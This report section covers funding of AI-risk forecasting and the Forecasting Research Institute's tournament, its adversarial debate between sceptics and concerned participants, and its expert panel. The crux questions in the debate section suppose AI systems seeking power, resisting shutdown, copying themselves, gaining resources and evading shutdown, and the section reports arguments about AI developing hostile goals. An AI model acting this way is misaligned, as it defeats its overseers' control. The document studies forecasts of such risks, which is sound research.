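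Small funders of this kind can back a forecasting project before it has users or a track record, when a large foundation has the least evidence to judge it by. They also draw on a small group of people. Ozzie Gooen, who founded QURI, was a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, and SFF recommended about $2.8 million for that fund between 2021 and 2023. The totals below exclude the Long-Term Future Fund's own spending on forecasting.

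### Who paid for the XPT

The budget of the XPT, the best-known forecasting tournament on AI risk, is unclear. Open Philanthropy has said that it gave no money specifically for the XPT. It may consider its earlier planning grant to Tetlock's university separate from the tournament, and it made its large grants to FRI only after the XPT had ended.

Other donors must therefore have funded at least part of the prize money and staff time during the tournament. Their names and the amounts they gave could not be established, so the totals also exclude the XPT's costs.

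### A forecasting programme at a security think tank

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, has paid to start a forecasting programme at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a defence and security research institute in London. According to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, the programme will apply forecasting methods to strategic risks, establish them inside NATO governments and add forecasts made by AI.

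This grant, like Open Philanthropy's small grant for workshops with British policymakers, aims to get officials to use forecasts. IISS already deals with defence ministries, so it may reach officials more easily than a forecasting company would. A Founders Pledge staff member who investigated the grant expects much of the benefit to come from forming good questions and exposing disagreements.

The programme was running by June 2026 and produces IISS's *The Assessment* (2026), a podcast in which each episode begins with a forecast from an AI-powered platform and experts then look for its weaknesses. Producing a podcast is still far from changing how a NATO government makes decisions.

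The grant's size and date could not be established. It is not among the ten grants, totaling $1.68 million, in Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, which covers the charity's fund for global catastrophic risks. The money probably came from another source within Founders Pledge or arrived in 2026.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts "forecasting infrastructure" in an experimental portfolio, outside its three main portfolios on conflict between great powers, AI and biosecurity. It also describes philanthropic money for catastrophic risk as concentrated among a few large funders, whose help can be too slow, too constrained by politics or too closely tied to particular actors. An institute that advises governments might therefore prefer a smaller donor.

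### How much came from one funder

Open Philanthropy gave more than $44 million in forecasting grants, about 92% of the total if the only other funding counted is SFF's $4 million. Adding the Future Fund's entire $8 million for epistemic institutions lowers the share to 79%. Adding SFF's grants to AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project as well lowers it to 72%, but that figure understates Open Philanthropy's share because it omits the $4.1 million Open Philanthropy gave to Epoch AI for similar research. The Future Fund's awards after mid-June 2022 are also missing. A reasonable estimate is that Open Philanthropy provided between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the known money.

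Some of the remaining money comes from the same fortune. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, joined Tallinn as a donor through SFF in 2026. He accounted for $291,000 of the $298,000 that SFF recommended that year for Sage, which develops forecasting software.

SFF expects to distribute $63.6 million from its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its original estimate. Sage's award, about 0.5% of the total, was the only one for a forecasting platform, tool or team of the kind in the table. The AI Futures Project received more than four times as much as Sage.

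The organisations that relied most on Open Philanthropy would find it hard to replace its support with grants from SFF at SFF's present level of interest. FRI's current grant is worth about $3.4 million a year, and SFF has never recommended a grant to FRI. Metaculus received $2.75 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2024 alone, more than twice the most SFF has recommended in any year for all forecasting platforms, tools and teams combined.

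## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run a tournament on existential risk. At the time, people who wanted estimates of this risk often cited the philosopher Toby Ord. In his book *The Precipice*, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. Karger, now FRI's research director, recalls in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group. They designed the XPT to provide one.

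The organisers also wanted the participants to argue. Argument mostly did not shift people's forecasts, although the organisers had expected it to, as they later admitted in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

### Who took part

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), lists 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Hadshar, writing with FRI, swaps the totals for superforecasters and experts, but Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 that the swapped totals allow.

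FRI looked for experts at organisations that work on existential risk, in university departments and in company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts reviewed their publications and work histories, and a third settled disagreements. The successful applicants ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading labs to graduate students in synthetic biology. FRI approached many superforecasters individually and posted on a forum where they decide which projects to join. For comparison, it asked several hundred members of the public the main risk questions in a separate survey.

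### Four stages and three kinds of reward

FRI spent about six months writing definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to three pages. Every participant had to answer the questions about existential risk and also received a random selection from 45 others, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run. FRI left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information. It asked about them in a survey afterwards.

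The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their first forecasts privately.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

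Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

FRI could pay for accuracy on short-run questions because the outcomes would show who was right. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own answers and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

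These incentives did not directly reward anyone for changing their mind about the year 2100. A participant could put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, correctly predict that the experts would say 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%, and score perfectly without changing their own forecast. The persuasion prizes gave participants a reason to write well, but their readers had no similar incentive to change their minds.

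### The estimates

The table gives the median final forecasts. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | AI |
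| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | AI |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | Nuclear |

The group medians are fairly stable. For extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the median is two to five times the bottom, depending on the group. Individual forecasts varied far more, as the earlier comparison of good and bad predictors showed.

The gap in percentage points between domain experts and superforecasters was widest for AI, at about 10 points for catastrophe and 2.6 points for extinction. Among the main risks, it was narrowest for nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. But the two disagreements were almost the same size in relative terms. AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and nuclear experts put extinction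 by nuclear war at about seven times theirs. The ratio matters when multiplying a probability by the harm involved, while a government that wants to keep a risk below, say, 5% needs the percentages.

Superforecasters ranked the risks differently for catastrophe and extinction. They thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. They put pathogens, natural and engineered together, at 1.8% for catastrophe and only 0.012% for extinction. Judging by their teams' written arguments, one reason may be that millions of people live in very remote places. Several teams doubted that even an advanced AI would devote the resources needed to kill them.

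The groups did agree about the risk of extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes, which both put at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence against the simple explanation that experts exaggerate every small probability. Both groups used base rates from the geological and astronomical record for these risks.

### How far the two sides moved

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the medians for extinction by AI at the start and the end.

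| Stage | Superforecasters | AI experts | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First private forecast | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 points | 12 to 1 |
| Final forecast | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 points | 8 to 1 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters roughly halved in percentage points, but only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, moving slightly further from the experts' initial estimates. On a logarithmic scale, which treats a fall from 6% to 3% the same as a fall from 0.6% to 0.3%, the gap narrowed by about a sixth.

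The narrowing is statistically significant if every forecast is treated as independent, but forecasts from people who had argued in the same team for weeks were not independent, and Karger puts little weight on the result. He also suggests that news during those months may have made the experts less worried, as AI safety was getting more attention. Forecasts of extinction by AI by 2050 and of extinction from any cause converged somewhat. On the shorter-run questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for FRI to measure movement properly, which Karger calls a flaw in the project.

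### Why so few people changed their minds

In their 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners. It is less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when the risk of an embarrassing score was further off. This is a version of the weak-incentives explanation, and it implies that people's forecasts should be extreme for distant dates and sensible for near ones. The strongest believers in AI risk fit that pattern, since only their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme.

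The published finding could also arise without bias on either side. Karger points out that an exponential curve looks much like a flat line near its beginning, so two people who expect very different things of AI by 2100 might expect much the same by 2024.

Tiredness must have played some part. A comment under FRI's announcement cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Yet the AI medians include 88 of the 89 superforecasters and 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, so they probably count the last forecasts of people who had dropped out. Those people could not respond to later arguments. If their forecasts were counted, the final figures understate how much debate changes the forecasts of people who stay for it.

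Participants who stayed also had complaints. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and knew teammates only as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third recalled that by the time the two groups met, everyone had been working for months and no rule required anyone to post. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought 59 questions were too many for the persuasion and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability.

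Even so, low effort does not look like the main cause. FRI found that the most active participants rarely changed their minds, and a smaller, more closely guided debate it ran afterwards also ended with little agreement.

The two groups may have held different views of how the world works that a few months of argument could not change. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. A general belief about how well societies cope with danger could explain that pattern, but knowledge of AI cannot.

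The debates about AI followed similar lines. Those who expected trouble thought recent progress would continue, that companies and governments would give AI systems control of important functions for efficiency, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. Sceptics thought progress would slow, people would keep risky systems away from anything critical, and regulation would work.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about the consequences of advanced AI, and much less about whether it would arrive. The experts' median date for its arrival was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

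Part of the disagreement may be about timing. The experts' probability of extinction by AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI, defined much as the Future Fund had defined it, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and AI experts gave 6%. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, a much smaller ratio. Only 23 AI experts answered.

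Hadshar concludes from the same survey that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, from 0.225% among those who responded to 1%. This is doubtful because the tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, so respondents who read the question literally may hardly have changed their estimates.

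Distrust between the groups is the hardest explanation to test, because the evidence for it is anecdotal. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, describes exchanges that stalled after an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. McCluskey reports that many superforecasters saw the latest progress in AI as another round of hype, and that he could not get them to look more closely. In other exchanges, participants sometimes revised their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

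The two groups were closer on how to allocate resources. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share each time. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters in the final survey ranked nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar attributes the difference to superforecasters seeing AI as neglected, which would justify extra money even if they thought the risk was low. Karger also wonders whether the two groups might agree on policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm, even if their risk estimates still differed by a factor of ten.

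### Good predictors of others gave lower estimates

Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The difference was large for extinction by AI.

| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | All in the group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

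If skill at predicting other participants' forecasts reflects good judgement in general, it favours the lower figures, and the best-scoring experts' figures were within a factor of three of the best-scoring superforecasters'. Five experts are far too few to rely on, though. The same pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. Since most people in the tournament gave low numbers, anyone with a high estimate who assumed that others shared it would lose points, even if the estimate was sound.

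### Objections to the choice of participants

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. AI researchers who dismissed the subject were unlikely to volunteer to discuss it for months. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so a sample more representative of the profession would probably have given lower estimates. This doesn't establish which experts are right, since learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to learn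 them.

Karger replies that selection could also have worked in the other direction. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the risks were not real, which would leave a group more worried than superforecasters in general. He also notes that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier surveys, but people who answer surveys about human extinction may be unusual in the same way, which weakens that evidence.

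A second complaint is that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared them with Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record and higher estimates of AI risk. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had more technical knowledge and had thought about the question for longer, though the two groups had answered different sets of questions. McCluskey thought the tournament's experts also knew too little. He interacted with only a small fraction of the participants, but met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and considered himself as well informed about AI risk as the experts he dealt with.

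FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This offers some defence of the superforecasters, but the questions covered several subjects besides AI, and none tested what happens once AI systems become much more capable than people.

The answer to a practical question can depend on which group's forecasts are used. The economist Matt Clancy used XPT forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* to ask whether faster science is worth the added danger, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger advises running such calculations with both sets of forecasts and being less confident in any conclusion that changes. He also warns against averaging the two, because the true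 probability could lie outside the range between them.

### Objections to the numbers

FRI's survey of the public raises the most serious doubt about the estimates. When asked for percentages, people gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. FRI then showed the same people a list of rare events with their probabilities and asked again, this time for odds in the form "one in so many". Although nobody had offered a new argument about AI, the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. The median for any cause fell to one in 15 million.

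Some of that fall probably reflects the opposite bias, toward answers that are too low. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the examples and the format, because FRI changed both.

FRI has not tried this on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. A thousandfold reduction would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about one in 260,000. The participants also had an anchor. A forum commenter noticed that FRI's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates,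 four of them exactly 5%.

Karger's remedy is to study rare events with known frequencies. As an example, he asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about one person in 300,000, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Researchers can use such experiments to find which way of asking works best for risks like stings and lightning, but they would still have to assume that the same method works for extinction.

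The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after participants made their last changes on or before 31 October 2022. By 2024, Karger expected that both groups had guessed too low on the cost of the largest AI training run, which superforecasters had put at $35 million and experts at $65 million. Such surprises would not necessarily narrow the dispute, because the groups had differed more about what advanced AI would do than about when it would come. When FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most kept their earlier views, but a check that small, only six months after ChatGPT appeared, is weak evidence of what the same people would forecast now.

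## Structured debate between AI sceptics and the concerned

Some critics of the XPT thought its two sides had never properly absorbed each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, FRI tested that idea with a smaller, more closely guided debate called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and later in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025).

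### The two groups

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT. FRI chose them because they had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%, although three started at 10% or lower. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first candidates, and FRI then searched more widely.

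FRI asked participants for 3 to 10 hours a week over eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics spent some of the extra time on background study. Before the debate, they read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent programme of sceptical material for the concerned group, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics would become worried than of whether concerned participants would become less so.

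Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. In this project, cruxes were short-run questions whose answers should shift either side's forecast the most, even if the two sides ended up further apart. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

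### How far they moved

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
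| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, and as in the XPT, nearly all of the change came from the more worried group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none in that group raised theirs. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, and the three together account for about 70% of the group's combined fall. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, so the effect of the arguments alone is unknown, but it was probably small.

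Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One participant reported doubling a forecast simply because most other people had given higher numbers.

Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in these collaborations usually run new studies together, whereas FRI's participants had only arguments and the news to draw on.

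### Finding and ranking the cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions and asked for a ten-minute forecast on each. Four questions, three of them reworked from this list or closely related to it, received about an hour's work per person. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. FRI used those two answers and the participant's overall forecast to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

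The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ranked the questions by value of information, the expected shift in one person's forecast from learning the answer. It also expressed this value as a percentage of what the person would gain from knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The notes to *adversarial collab*, FRI's published data and code, include a question with zero value of information for one participant. The participant, under the alias Eve, put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people at 15%. Her risk estimate would stay at 3% whether or not such an attack happened.

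The table lists the highest-ranked questions with a deadline of 2030.

| Group | Event | Median share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 1.15% |
| Sceptics | Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% |
| Sceptics | An AI system deliberately sways a democratic election on its own | 0.03% |
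| Sceptics | Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 0.04% |
| Sceptics | The US and China join a well-funded international body for AI safety | 0.03% |
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% |
| Concerned | Major powers formally declare war on each other | 2.04% |
| Concerned | Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% |
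| Concerned | Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 1.51% |

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The evaluators in the concerned group's third question are METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. The rows are ordered by raw value of information, so the percentages do not always fall. Among sceptics, the METR question ranked eighth by raw value but second by percentage, at 0.90%.

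Several popular topics were not useful as cruxes. The median person on either side would not change their risk estimate after learning whether the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year to 2030, or whether a US law required tests before AI systems are deployed. The concerned gave such a law an 80% chance and the sceptics 10%, but neither group thought it had much bearing on the risk of catastrophe.

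### How much one answer could narrow the gap

For pairs of people, FRI used a second measure, the value of discrimination. It is based on how much each person's logarithmic score would improve if they switched to the other's forecast and the other were right. For forecasts *p* and *q*, the two gains add up to (*p* − *q*) × [log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*q*/(1 − *q*))]. The value of discrimination is the expected fall in that sum once the crux resolves. A negative value means that resolving the crux would probably increase the pair's disagreement.

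FRI calculated this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The METR question was the strongest crux overall. The pair in the middle of its ranking was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
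| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI combined the two probabilities in the first row by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. On the logarithmic measure, the pair's expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a drop from 22.7 to 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original gap. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%. By either calculation, the best short-run crux would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement between a typical pair.

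How much the gap is expected to narrow depends on whose probability of METR finding these abilities is right. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap does not change, because the possible rises and falls in her forecast cancel out on average. If Blake's 15% is correct, the expected gap shrinks to about 20.9 percentage points. Most of that narrowing would come from METR finding nothing and the concerned lowering their forecasts slightly. The median sceptic would raise their forecast of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if METR did find these abilities, but put the chance of that finding at only 1%.

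The question about alignment researchers would instead widen the gap for the typical pair by about 10%, because the concerned would react strongly to a change in the researchers' views, while most sceptics would ignore it.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the two sides had failed to engage with each other. The hours participants worked suggest that they did engage, as does a final survey in which each group summarised the other's main arguments fairly accurately. Sceptics knew that the concerned saw alignment as unsolved and developers as under pressure to cut corners. The concerned knew that sceptics doubted theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone.

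A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case leaves out the group's argument that human survival requires many things to go right. This omission may matter. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since people can repeat an argument without having seriously considered it.

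Judging by the cruxes, different expectations for the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement between the two groups about AI risk. This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. Participants may also have pictured different events for the same question. If asked to suppose that an AI system resists shutdown, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless laboratory result that technically counts.

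Longer-run expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (sceptics put the chance at 90%, the concerned at 88%). But when FRI asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the concerned, and three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and societies to hold back some powerful systems. They also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, while the concerned thought such goals quite likely.

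A participant suggested asking about longer periods and milder disasters, and the groups' answers to these questions were much closer. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would cause extinction, cut the population by half, or push average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
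| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The figures are medians for separate questions, so the columns do not add up to 100%. Over the whole thousand years, sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned 40%. This is weak evidence of agreement, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead and the groups expected the harm in different centuries. The first row is more useful for policy now. The concerned group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was nearly 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate of severe harm by the same date was less than five times theirs. Sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned, 4% against 2%, that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100.

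The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity would die out only after a long chain of unlikely events. The concerned reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. For each group, the most informative short-run question was whether like-minded people would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues interpret this mainly as trust in those people's judgement about new evidence, rather than a wish to conform.

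Readers of the online summary questioned this explanation. One objected that a preference for long theoretical arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned apply it to other subjects too, which the study did not test. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to justify it, while a sceptic can point to the past. If so, the two sides reasoned differently because of the positions they held, and the difference could not explain why they held them. The study cannot determine whether these objections are right, and its evidence for the worldview explanation comes mostly from the participants' comments.

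### What 22 people can show

Informed participants worked through each other's arguments for weeks and still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. FRI chose them for their disagreement, so the debate does not show how common either view is. Forecasts also varied within the groups. The most worried sceptic finished at 2%, close to the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, while the sceptics' forecasts differed by a factor of 20,000.

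With eleven people on each side, one unusual person can change a ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly drawing groups of eleven at random from the same participants, with some people appearing more than once. The alignment researchers question stayed near the top of the concerned group's ranking. The sceptics' first choice beat each other question in about three-quarters of the draws, but the order of most of their lower-ranked questions was largely due to chance.

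The conditional forecasts were also unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When FRI asked the group to spend an hour on a similar question, its median was 17%, below its starting forecast. People may misjudge what will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some later lowered their estimates substantially because AI had begun to get policymakers' attention.

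### Conditional trees

FRI never asked the debaters how they would respond to several surprising events together. It designed its conditional trees project to link such events. In a conditional tree, each answer leads to another question, and the branches end in estimates of the final risk.

Suppose, in an invented example, that METR has a 20% chance of finding self-copying AI by 2030, and that governments would then have a 50% chance of imposing strict controls. If extinction risk is 2% with the controls and 8% without them, the risk given the finding is 5%. If the risk without the finding is 0.5%, the overall risk is 1.4%. The tree shows how much of the risk depends on the political response, which a single conditional forecast would not show.

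McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts individually to find questions for such trees, instead of asking opponents to find cruxes in debate. Superforecasters rated the resulting questions, on average, nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms.

This fits the debate's finding that familiar topics such as economic growth make poor cruxes. However, the projects were not fully independent, because FRI also considered the interviewed experts' suggestions when it chose questions for the debate. The ratings are also one-sided. Superforecasters made up most of the debate's sceptical group, and the two sides valued different questions, so AI safety researchers might have ranked the same list quite differently.

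## Repeated surveys of AI experts

The XPT and the debate that followed it each recorded people's views over a few weeks or months, which was too short to see how forecasts change as AI develops. In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people almost every month and will run for at least three years. Open Philanthropy and an individual donor, Craig Falls, helped pay for it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's aim as collecting forecasts from the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, on questions precise enough to check later.

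### Who is on the panel

The panel started with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. FRI built lists of experts in four fields. It chose computer scientists by their citations and highly rated conference papers, and economists largely by their standing or their work on technology. For industry, it looked for people who had contributed to leading AI models or worked at well-funded AI companies. It drew the policy list from institutions prominent in debates about AI.

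| Field | People on FRI's lists | Completed a survey | Share | Final size of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |

The final groups are larger partly because FRI reassigned people according to their current jobs. The other additions probably came mostly through recommendations, since FRI let invitees suggest colleagues and sent 172 more invitations as a result.

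About 7% of the people on the lists took part. The share was lowest in industry, where some staff know about their companies' unreleased AI systems. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

FRI gives more weight to the answers of people from underrepresented groups, so that the panel resembles its original lists in observable ways. Murphy and colleagues found that this weighting did not change their main conclusions. However, weighting cannot correct for differences that FRI doesn't observe. If researchers who think AI forecasting is a waste of time mostly declined to take part, giving more weight to other panelists' answers would not make up for their absence.

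The superforecasters were recruited through Good Judgment Inc., which maintains a list of them. Sixty of the 67 invited had joined by the time FRI published its first results. The public group is weighted to match the US population, but it consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, so its members are probably more patient with forecasting questions than most Americans.

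### How a wave works

Each survey, or "wave", has a theme. Panelists see background information, historical figures where these exist, and the rule for resolving each question. For many quantities, they give a middle forecast, a low forecast that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high forecast that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90, and the median member of the public 29.

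FRI pays people to participate and bases part of their reward on accuracy, using proper scoring rules. Earlier surveys of AI researchers generally paid respondents the same amount regardless of accuracy. Rewards for accuracy still do little to improve forecasts about 2100.

Most panelists return for later surveys. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey, in August and September 2025. FRI had completed ten waves by July 2026. The fifth covered security and geopolitics, the sixth economic effects, and the seventh robotics. The fifth also included a question about when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes FRI's summary of the answers.

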